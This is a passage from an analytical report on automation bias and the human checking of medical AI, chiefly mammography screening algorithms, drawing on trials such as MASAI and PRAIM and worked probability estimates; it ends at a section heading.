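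Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points and is unlikely to be chance, but the study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

Workload is one possible explanation. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived and may have paid less attention to each. Their adenoma detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, which was lower than their rate without it a few months before. They may have lost skill that the software only partly replaced. But the figures would look the same if a heavier workload or a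 different mix of patients had lowered detection overall and the software had added three percentage points back.

Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently. The team also did not establish whether the drop was reversible.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what such a study would ideally measure. Their "skilling effect" is

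(unaided results after a period with the algorithm) − (unaided results if the clinician had never had it),

with both measured at the same point in time. A negative value means a loss of skill. The Polish study compared two different periods and had no clinicians who never used the software. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising clinicians to start and stop using an algorithm at different times, while others always or never have it. They also define a "habituation effect", the difference between long-standing users and first-time users when both have the algorithm, which would show whether people check less as they get used to it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed took any account of behaviour changing with repeated use.

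A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) prospectively studied doctors with different levels of experience. The Hungarian news site Life.hu describes what appears to be this trial, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, and reports no significant change in unaided performance. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest loss, but the result makes it harder to treat the Polish drop as a general rule.

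Trainees may even benefit from using detection software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with the software later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The colonoscopy results don't yet justify that much worry, and they come from examinations with the software off. Doctors who find fewer adenomas unaided would presumably also find fewer of those the software misses, but the main comparison did not test this.

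### Blame for disagreeing

A reader can suspect that an output is wrong and still follow it because disagreeing is risky. In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, about 75% faulted a radiologist who had overruled a correct alert after one reading, compared with 53% when the radiologist had done two readings.

Wrongly overruling an alert can have worse consequences than wrongly following one. The patient may suffer serious harm if a radiologist overrules a correct alert, and the file contains a record of the warning. A radiologist who follows a false alert exposes the patient to an unnecessary scan, but the patient will probably never complain.

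Suppose, as an invented figure, that 5% of people would fault a radiologist for following a false alert, and that the radiologist cares only about avoiding blame. Overruling is then the safer choice only if

0.75 × q < 0.05 × (1 − q),

where q is the chance that the alert is right. This means that q must be below about 6%. A radiologist who was 90% sure that an alert was false would still follow it. Using the figure for two readings raises the limit only to about 9%, so a second look would reduce the blame considerably without doing much to change the safer choice.

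Real radiologists also care about sparing patients unnecessary tests, so the pressure to agree is weaker than this. Its strength in practice is unclear, because mock jurors' verdicts don't show what radiologists do. The most direct evidence is that two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment gave legal reasons for following up doubtful marks.

The jurors' verdicts also concern alerts, so they explain commission errors better than omission errors. A reader who agrees with a negative output may feel safer because the software missed the cancer too, just as people may feel less responsible for a decision they share. But this is a guess about a different situation from the one the jurors judged.

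### Experts on their own work

These causes may affect experts doing their normal work less than other people. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who are paid by the task and so have an incentive to hurry, on problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

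The counts of five, two and three add up to ten, not nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something already in front of them, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. Weaker evidence of bias in a study also doesn't necessarily mean that the bias was smaller.

Still, the pattern is a good reason not to apply the results from students and invented diseases directly to a specialist clinic. The students in the prescribing experiment were not yet qualified, and Vinas and colleagues deliberately chose a disease no physician could know anything about. But expertise does not fully protect against missing errors, because the NHS readers were doing a version of their everyday job when they missed the unmarked cancers.

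### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Most of these causes should have little effect on a dramatic error that the clinician actually looks at. A doctor could catch the displaced hip fracture that the Adelaide network missed by glancing at the image. Healthy hips practically never look like that, so the finding is strong enough to act on however rarely the network errs. A doctor would have to lose a great deal of skill to miss it. The risk of blame favours overruling the network, since few jurors would excuse a doctor who sent home a patient with a plainly broken hip because the software had found nothing. The doctor also learns at once that the network can fail, without comparing recovery rates.

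Inattention can let even dramatic errors through. If a busy doctor has seen hundreds of correct outputs and now skims the images, or reads only the result, they can miss an obvious fracture as easily as a faint one. The rarity of errors and a heavy workload are therefore the main threats to the human check on dramatic errors.

All these causes can let subtle errors through. A faint density takes a long search to find, is weak evidence once found, and requires the skill that might fade. A reader who dismisses it may never learn the outcome, and one who suspects that a faint mark is false will find it hard to justify overruling the alert. This fits the research that Ziadeh and Knoche cite, in which people relied on AI most when the evidence was uncertain or conflicting. In extreme cases, they sometimes didn't look at the prediction at all.

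The nine unsafe medicines in the prescribing experiment were also hard to spot. The researchers had designed them all to be unambiguous mistakes, and a pharmacist judged one potentially lethal and five others a serious danger, but students missed them 78% of the time when the alerts were wrong. A drug's name on a list doesn't look alarming, and students could see the danger only by comparing the reference with the patient's history.

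## When two human checks are better than one

A second reader may catch a faint cancer that the first missed. Screening programmes that read every mammogram twice rely on this. The gain depends on how often each reader misses a cancer and how often both miss the same one.

### The chance that both readers miss

Suppose the first reader misses an error with probability m₁ and the second with probability m₂. The chance that both miss it is

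m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

m₁·m₂ is the chance that both would miss the error if their misses were unrelated. Two readers who each miss 29% of cancers would then both miss 8.4% of them (0.29 × 0.29).

The rest of the formula is the extra risk that comes from missing the same cases. The correlation, r, is 0 if one reader's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Multiplying r by the square root gives the added probability. The square root reflects how much each reader's success varies from case to case, so it is zero if either reader misses every case or none, and largest when both miss half. For two readers who each miss 29%, it is about 0.21. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 8.2 percentage points and roughly doubles the chance that both miss, to 16.6%.

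Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and an algorithm misses six of the 60. Of the cancers that the tool missed in the NHS eye-tracking experiment, readers typically missed 29% when they read unaided and 61% when they used the tool, according to AuntMinnie. At those rates, a single reader would miss 1.7 of the six cancers unaided and 3.7 after seeing the algorithm's output. The expected numbers for two readers are as follows.

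| Who saw the algorithm's output | Missed by both, r = 0 | Missed by both, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One reader | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Both readers | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Even if their errors are uncorrelated, two readers who have both seen the output miss more of these six cancers than one unaided reader does. This is a good reason to keep the output from at least one reader until that reader has decided. It isn't a reason to hide the output from everybody, since it may help readers find the other 54 cancers.

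The example rests on generous assumptions. The miss rates are medians from a small test set enriched with cancers and algorithm errors, and the example applies them as if they held for every reader and every missed cancer. It also has no arbitration, so a woman is recalled if either reader wants to recall her. An arbiter could dismiss some of the cancers that only one reader noticed.

### Why readers miss the same cancers

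Two readers who never communicate can still make correlated errors, because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all cancers are obvious to every reader and that each reader has a 58% chance of missing any of the other half. Each reader then misses 29% overall. Both miss 58% × 58% of the hard half, which is 16.8% of all cancers, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.4.

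In the southern Netherlands, 13 radiologists read 99,013 mammograms in pairs without seeing each other's decisions, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, found that the first readers detected 616 cancers and the second readers another 82. Six more were found because the radiographer was suspicious, and 162 appeared as interval cancers. The first readers therefore missed 250 of the 866 cancers, or 29%.

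If the second readers had been as good as the first and their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 178 of the 250 cases the first readers missed. They caught 82, about a third, which implies a correlation of about 0.54 between the first and second readers' misses.

That estimate is probably too high as a measure of human error, because it counts every interval cancer as a miss by both readers, including those that no one could have seen. The reviews of earlier films described above found signs of an abnormality in at most 27% of interval cancers. If 27% had been visible here, the correlation would be about 0.25. Either way, the second reading helped, but much less than an independent second check would have. The second readers also recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer, six or seven for each extra cancer they found.

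An algorithm's output can further raise the correlation between two readers' errors. If the software fails to mark a faint cancer on a mammogram and both readers see its output, both get the same false reassurance. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines so it could survive the loss of one, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three.

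The worked example includes only part of this effect, the rise in each reader's miss rate from 29% to 61%. Shared output could also raise r, for instance if the missing mark sways every reader on some cancers and none on others.

### Seeing the first reader's decision

Readers can also influence each other. Radiologists use the term "alliterative error" for a mistake that a second reader repeats after learning what the first one concluded. In England, the screening software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, but only some centres use this setting.

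Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this variation to compare blinded and unblinded second reading in 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres. All disagreements between readers went to arbitration. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. In the unblinded group, the first reader wanted to recall 39,407 women, so the 5.6-point difference amounts to about 2,200 women on whom the readers agreed but might have disagreed if the second had been blinded. Most of these women would have skipped arbitration, although some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers favoured recall.

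Knowing that the first reader had passed a mammogram as normal made no such difference. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of those the first had passed, whether or not the second reader was blinded to the first's decision. Reassuringly, second readers also detected about 0.8 additional cancers per 1,000 women under both arrangements, judging by the difference between the number of cancers the first readers detected and the final total.

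The centres that blinded their second readers may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though first readers had no earlier decision to see in either case. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspected that confounding explained at least part of the difference in recall. Still, blinding was also associated with fewer recalls in the six centres that used both arrangements, where differences between centres matter less.

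An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues cite, suggests a larger effect on missed cancers. The programme's sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% without, though blinded reading also led to more biopsies that found no cancer. There was no arbitration, so nobody could overrule a reader who wanted to recall a woman. If unblinded reading lowered sensitivity, the most likely reason is therefore that second readers went along with a first reader's "normal". There is no sign of this in the English figures.

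A second reader who sees an algorithm's output before reading is in much the same position as one who sees the first reader's decision. The English results suggest that a positive output would suppress disagreement most, whereas in the NHS eye-tracking experiment the harm came from marks the software failed to make. The two studies differ too much to show that readers are more easily reassured by software than by a colleague. For instance, the English study observed routine work, in which almost all the women were healthy.

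### Two people watching one machine

Laboratory experiments on pairs are less encouraging than the evidence on double reading. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it had failed to announce.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

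A person who misses 1.85 events out of six misses about 31%. If two such people missed events independently, they would both miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size should have detected an improvement that large. But the second student was only a partial check, because only the "pilot" could respond to events and the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor the flight. A second radiologist who examines the mammogram separately and records a decision is a much stronger check.

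People may also try less hard when they know that somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In two experiments described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even when both partners' results were combined, the team did no better than one person.

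The loss of effort may not be enough to explain that last result. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures. A 25% reduction brings this down to 45%, but two people who each find 45% independently would together find about 70%. In general, if d is the share that one person finds alone, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75d)²,

which is more than d unless d is above about 89%. So either people working alone were already finding nearly all the failures, or the partners tended to overlook the same ones.

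Other participants who had a partner expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also compared people who expected individual feedback with people who did not. Participants who had merely heard that a crewmate would monitor the same process cross-checked it less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

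*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) extended this research to teams of people and robots inspecting circuit boards for defects. Gizmodo reported that people found fewer defects if they heard that a competent robot had already checked the board. A radiologist who knows that an algorithm has read a mammogram is in a similar position, even without seeing its output. Hiding the output prevents the radiologist from copying a wrong answer but does not remove the temptation to leave some of the work to the software.

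Hospitals also use two-person checks for medicines, for example when a second nurse confirms a dose before the patient receives it. There is little evidence that such checks work. In 2023, researchers reviewed studies of double-checking across high-consequence industries. They found few studies, and those did not show that two people detected more errors than one. This does not show that the second person is useless. The benefit may depend on what that person does. A nurse makes a separate check by working out the dose from the prescription before comparing answers, but not by looking at a colleague's calculation and agreeing with it.

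Breast screening is closer to the first kind of check, and the Dutch second readers did find 82 more cancers. Loafing could still have affected the readers without anyone noticing. The first readers knew that a colleague would read every mammogram after them, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that the first readers might have read differently without a second reader.

### Simulating the choice of pathway

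Where a programme places the algorithm determines which readers it can influence. In 2024, researchers in Victoria, Australia, simulated several arrangements using the records of 149,105 screening examinations. The state's programme uses independent double reading, and a third radiologist, who can see both readers' decisions, settles disagreements.

The researchers first assumed that the algorithm had no influence on any human decision.

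| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, third if they disagree | 79.8% | 96.0% | None |
| Algorithm replaces one of the two | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Algorithm decides the clearest cases alone | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| Algorithm sends the lowest-scoring 90% to one radiologist | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |
| Algorithm alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |

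The average radiologist reading alone had a sensitivity of 66.3%. Two such readers with independent misses would both miss about 11% of cancers, but the existing system missed 20%. After a small allowance for cancers that the third reader dismissed, the estimated correlation between the two radiologists' misses is about 0.4, and the correlation between a radiologist's misses and the algorithm's is about the same. Much of the gain from replacing a radiologist therefore seems to come from the algorithm being the better reader, with little sign that it missed different cancers. Both estimates count every interval cancer as a miss, so they carry the same uncertainty as the Dutch estimate.

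The researchers then simulated the algorithm's influence on the human readers. Whenever a reader disagreed with the algorithm, the simulated reader switched to its answer with probability p. In one version, readers could switch only when the algorithm was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third in either case. They used the third version to represent automation bias.

Replacing one radiologist with the algorithm was the most robust arrangement, because only the third reader saw the algorithm's decision. That reader had to reverse about 30% of disagreements before the system's sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading. This was true whether the reader followed the algorithm indiscriminately or only when it was wrong. If the reader always followed it, sensitivity would be 75.0%, the same as if the algorithm worked alone.

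A 30% margin leaves less room for automation bias than it seems to. Among cancers the tool had missed, the NHS readers in effect missed 45% of those they would have found unaided. The radiologists in Milan changed a third of their correct ratings after seeing a wrong suggestion. A third reader in Victoria would have more reason to resist the tool's suggestion, knowing that a colleague had wanted to recall the woman.

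The arrangement that sends most women to a single radiologist depends much more on how readers respond to the algorithm, because every reader saw its decision. If readers accepted half of its corrections and none of its mistakes, sensitivity rose to about 83%, better than ordinary double reading. If they accepted its mistakes and none of its corrections, sensitivity fell to about 73%. Readers who always followed the algorithm did about as well as readers who ignored it, slightly below the existing standard. The arrangement matched ordinary double reading only if readers accepted at least 15% of the algorithm's corrections without adopting its errors. The case for it therefore depends on readers being able to tell good advice from bad, which the experiments with readers found they can do only in part.

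In programmes with a single reader, automation bias improved the results. The algorithm was better than the average radiologist, so radiologists who deferred to it more often did better overall. With a worse algorithm, deferring more often would have lowered performance. Deferring also doesn't help readers find the cancers the algorithm misses, and a reader who defers completely will miss all of them.

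Some of the results also depend on how the researchers modelled the third reader. They assumed this reader would have the historical sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 56.3% on every disputed case, including disputes that arose only because the algorithm had replaced a radiologist. Those figures come from disagreements between two people. A third reader might be more willing to dismiss a suspicion raised only by software, which would shrink the apparent gain in sensitivity.

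The simulation also did not allow for cancer becoming rarer among the women sent to a single reader, although readers tend to miss a larger share of cancers when they expect to find fewer. It applied the same switching rate to every kind of disagreement. If real readers switch mainly on faint cancers, both members of a pair are likely to switch on the same ones, and the second reader will add less protection than a uniform rate implies.

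## Whether human reading catches the cancers that screening algorithms miss

A simulation has to assume how readers will respond to an algorithm, but programmes in Sweden and Germany have now used algorithms in screening several hundred thousand women. Some of those women had cancers that the algorithm scored as low risk, which either a person found at screening or were discovered later.

### Computer-aided detection in routine use

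Computer-aided detection, the older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, spread widely before anyone knew whether it helped in everyday practice. More than 83% of American facilities adopted it, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023). American mammograms usually have only one reader, so the software was that reader's only backup. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied its routine use in the United States and found that it either did not help or made performance worse.

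In Britain, where two people read each mammogram, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested whether one reader with the software could replace two. Sharma and colleagues summarise the result as lower specificity and a significant increase in recalls.

The older software only marked images, and the usual number of people still read them. Some current algorithms also determine whether one or two people read each examination.

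### One reader for most women in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used risk scores from a commercial algorithm called Transpara to determine whether one radiologist or two read each examination, and the software also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, with 1 to 7 counting as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations and one read all the others, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

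The reduction in work follows almost directly from this rule. When researchers ran the same version of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms, it gave about 10% of them a score of 10. If two readers handle those and one reader handles the rest, a programme needs about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% that MASAI measured.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
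|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These rates and the group sizes, both from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the ratio between the two rates as 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was probably smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance, but it did not show a decrease. *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) introduces the result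 as a significant fall, but a difference this size could easily be chance.

The totals also don't show what happened to the cancers with low scores, because Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives the interval cancers for each group as a whole, not by risk score. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in the article that her team was still reviewing the interval cancers to determine which ones readers had missed and whether they had been visible. The team is also running the algorithm on the control group's mammograms, which should show how often two unaided readers find a cancer with a low score. That comparison is needed to judge the single readers in the AI group.

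### Low-scoring cancers in Norway

For now, the best substitute comes from Norway, where researchers ran algorithms on old mammograms that two radiologists had read independently without AI. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), Larsen, Lee and colleagues tested two versions of Transpara on 117,709 examinations. MASAI used the older version, 1.7. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), Hovda, Larsen and colleagues tested another commercial algorithm, Vara.

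| Algorithm | Examinations counted as low-scoring | Cancers the two readers found | Cancers that surfaced within two years | Share found by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 1.7 | Scores 1–7 (68%) | 32 | 61 | 34% |
| Transpara 2.1 | Scores 1–7 (68%) | 10 | 67 | 13% |
| Vara 2.8 | Lowest 70% | 107 | 625 | 15% |
| Vara 2.8 | Lowest 50% | 21 | 342 | 6% |

These shares make the readers look worse than they were, because many interval cancers were not visible at screening. Reviewers who looked back at earlier mammograms have reached very different figures for how many were visible. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that reviewers classed 12.9% of interval cancers in a British group as missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which covers only 46 cancers, reports that reviewers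 judged 17% to be clear misses and another 22% to have shown small but significant signs.

If 13% to 39% of the 61 interval cancers in the first row were visible, then 40 to 56 low-scoring cancers could have been found, and the Norwegian readers found 32 of them, or 57% to 80%. The true share may be near the top of that range, because interval cancers with low scores are probably harder to see than interval cancers in general. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss review, an algorithm put 51% of the potentially missed interval cancers in its high-risk category, but only 15% of those that showed no sign on the screening mammogram.

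So two unaided readers catch a good share of the visible cancers that an algorithm scores as low risk, but one reader would catch fewer. For 40 of the 107 cancers in the third row, only one of the two radiologists was suspicious, and only mildly. A single reader, chosen at random from the two for each mammogram, would have passed about 20 of those 40 as normal, nearly a fifth of all 107.

Some cancers that algorithms score low are easy to see. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020), an algorithm gave low scores to seven cancers, and a panel of radiologists judged six of them clearly visible. Six of the seven looked like a lump with spikes radiating from it, a classic sign of cancer. But people had already found all seven at screening, so most were bound to be visible.

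The two versions of Transpara show how a better algorithm changes the reader's task. The old version gave a low score to 32 of the cancers that people had found, while the new version gave a low score to only ten. Low-scoring interval cancers rose slightly, from 61 to 67. The new version therefore leaves readers to find mostly cancers that two people had already failed to see, and they will find few of them however carefully they look.

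### The safety net and the "normal" tag in PRAIM

Of the three studies, only the German PRAIM study gives a direct count of low-scoring cancers found by people who could see the algorithm's result. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and each could choose ordinary viewing software or a viewer containing Vara for each examination (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the Vara viewer. For 59% of them, only one radiologist used it, so the other did not see Vara's results.

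The viewer tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opens them, and only a human can correct a wrong tag. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the algorithm rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

The safety net appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted its suggestion for 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group.

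The algorithm also scored the control group's examinations, so outcomes for the women it tagged as normal can be compared between the two groups.

| Per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to consensus | 519 | 509 |
| Recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancer found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers in the AI group found 20 cancers that the algorithm had tagged as normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. This is what one would expect if the tag made readers less watchful. The median reading time also fits this explanation, at 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

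The other rows fit that explanation less well. If radiologists had simply trusted the tag, they would have recalled fewer women, but they recalled slightly more. The study was not randomised, and the tag was visible in the worklist before radiologists chose their viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the Vara viewer and the rest in ordinary software, which was better for examining suspicious cases. If a few also switched after spotting something on a tagged examination, they would have moved cancers into the control group. There were only 45 cancers in total, so the AI group's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the control group's rate to equal to it.

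Even if the tag led readers to miss 16 cancers, the safety net probably helped them find many more. The overall result was good for the women screened, but the 204 cancers are evidence that software catches human errors and don't show whether people catch errors made by the software.

The publication does not report how many cancers surfaced later among women whose examinations were tagged as normal, because counting them takes two to three years of follow-up, but the Norwegian results for Vara allow a rough estimate. The algorithm tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, which is between the 50% and 70% in the table above. At Norwegian rates, about 90 to 160 cancers would surface within two years among the German women with a "normal" tag, though most of these would probably not have been visible at screening.

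Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with the actual 17.6%. Its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's. For each cancer found among the tagged examinations, people read about 7,700 of them and recalled 95 women. These figures are a serious argument for leaving such mammograms to the algorithm, provided it keeps working as well as it did in the study.

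### Radiologists who could not see the algorithm's result

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial led from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the algorithm's result. The algorithm could flag a case for consensus discussion even if both radiologists had judged it normal. This allowed the researchers to compare different combinations of radiologists and the algorithm on the same women.

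The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that one radiologist plus an algorithm detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and an algorithm alone detected 0.98 times as many. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that replacing one radiologist with an algorithm also reduced false positives.

These ratios are net results. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, the algorithm might have missed 2 and found no others, or missed 12 and found 10 others. The ratios therefore don't show how many cancers that the algorithm had scored low were caught by a radiologist, and they don't count cancers that were diagnosed later.

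The trial's design suits counting the low-scoring cancers that unaided readers find, because the algorithm could not influence either radiologist. For the same reason, the trial can't show how well people check an algorithm once they rely on it. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the algorithm in mid-2023. The remaining radiologist now knows that the other reader is a machine.

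Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring what the second human reader contributes. They simulated the same arrangement with a different algorithm on 275,900 past examinations from Britain and Hungary. When the first reader and the algorithm disagreed, the simulation used the historical arbitration result or, if there was none, the second reader's decision. A cancer that the algorithm flagged but both readers had cleared therefore did not count as detected. Compared with the historical readings, the simulated arrangement could miss an additional cancer only if the first reader and the algorithm had both missed it but the second reader had caught it. It could detect an additional cancer only if the first reader and the algorithm had both flagged it but arbitration had dismissed it.

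Overall, the simulation found between 1% and 3% fewer cancers than each site's double reading had. At the British sites, the difference was about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Several of the researchers worked for the algorithm's developer, Kheiron, but the calculation leaves out any cancers that only the algorithm would have found, which works against the product.

Human readers and the algorithm often missed the same cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 experiment with an algorithm as the first reader. The human second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the algorithm had also missed.

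### Why interval cancers can't test the human check alone

An interval-cancer rate counts together the cancers that the algorithm marked but the reader dismissed and those that the algorithm scored low and the reader passed. This is a strength when deciding whether to adopt a pathway, because a missed cancer does the same harm whichever part of the system missed it. But the rate can hide a failure in one part of the system if another part improves.

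MASAI's own numbers leave room for this. At the Norwegian rate, two unaided readers would have found about 14 cancers with scores of 1 to 7 among the 53,043 women in the AI group. In MASAI, a single reader had to find them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that these readers found none, and that all 14 surfaced as interval cancers. If AI support prevented 25 other interval cancers, the total would be

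93 − 25 + 14 = 82,

which is the number the trial observed. The total would also be 82 if the readers had found all 14 and AI support had prevented only 11 others. Preventing 25 is quite plausible, since the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening than the control group did. The trial's interval-cancer rate is therefore compatible with a human check that caught every one of these cancers and with one that caught none.

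Sensitivity has the same limitation, and it also rises when screening finds more slow-growing cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had its 339 or so screen-detected cancers but as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.5%. Most of the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore did not require any fall in interval cancers.

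To measure the human check separately, researchers would have to take the cancers the algorithm scored low, have radiologists judge which were visible on the screening mammogram, and count how many of those the original readers had found. They would also need the same count for readers who had not seen the algorithm's output. MASAI's planned analyses could provide much of this data.

### Rare failures and later versions

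Even a trial of 100,000 women can miss a problem, because fewer than 1% of them have cancer. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, and even that difference was not quite statistically significant. Interval cancers are rarer still, and the final result can't rule out an 18% increase, or about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

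A failure limited to one type of cancer would be much harder to notice. Suppose 1% of cancers had a particular appearance, and the algorithm gave them all low scores and readers missed them all. The AI group had about 420 cancers, so the failure would have added about four to its 82 interval cancers. Chance alone could easily raise or lower the number of interval cancers by 18. In a programme that screened a million women, the same failure would affect about 80 of them.

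The MASAI trial also took place at four Swedish centres and covered only one round of screening, as the radiologist Wendie Berg noted in the interviews that Hall published. She added that researchers had widely validated the software on other populations and equipment. That validation supports the software's accuracy, but testing the software alone can't show how a single reader in another country will handle its mistakes.

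Its result also applies to Transpara 1.7, and version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues found that the update performed better overall, with an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.908 for the old version, for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. With the update, 58 screen-detected cancers moved up to the top score of 10, but 11 moved down from it. Both radiologists had independently considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious.

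The old version gave 90 of the 200 interval cancers a score of 10 and the new version gave 89, but 23 had risen to 10 and 24 had fallen below it. Under MASAI's rules, a cancer that scores below 10 is read by one person instead of two. A programme that compared only the totals would miss that the update had changed the number of readers for nearly a quarter of these women.

This update was an improvement, but a faulty one, or a change to the X-ray machines like the one in Grampian, could lower the scores of many more cancers, and interval cancers would reveal the problem too slowly. They take two years or more to accumulate, and by then a clinic would be using a later version. Vara's developers updated its underlying models three times during PRAIM's 20 months, so each version was in use for about five months on average.

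Counting the low-scoring cancers that people find at screening would give an earlier warning, as long as people still read those mammograms. But in PRAIM's AI group, people found only about one such cancer a month across all sites. Even if an update doubled that number, a programme of this size would probably need half a year or more to distinguish the change from chance.

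## What happens when readers and algorithm disagree

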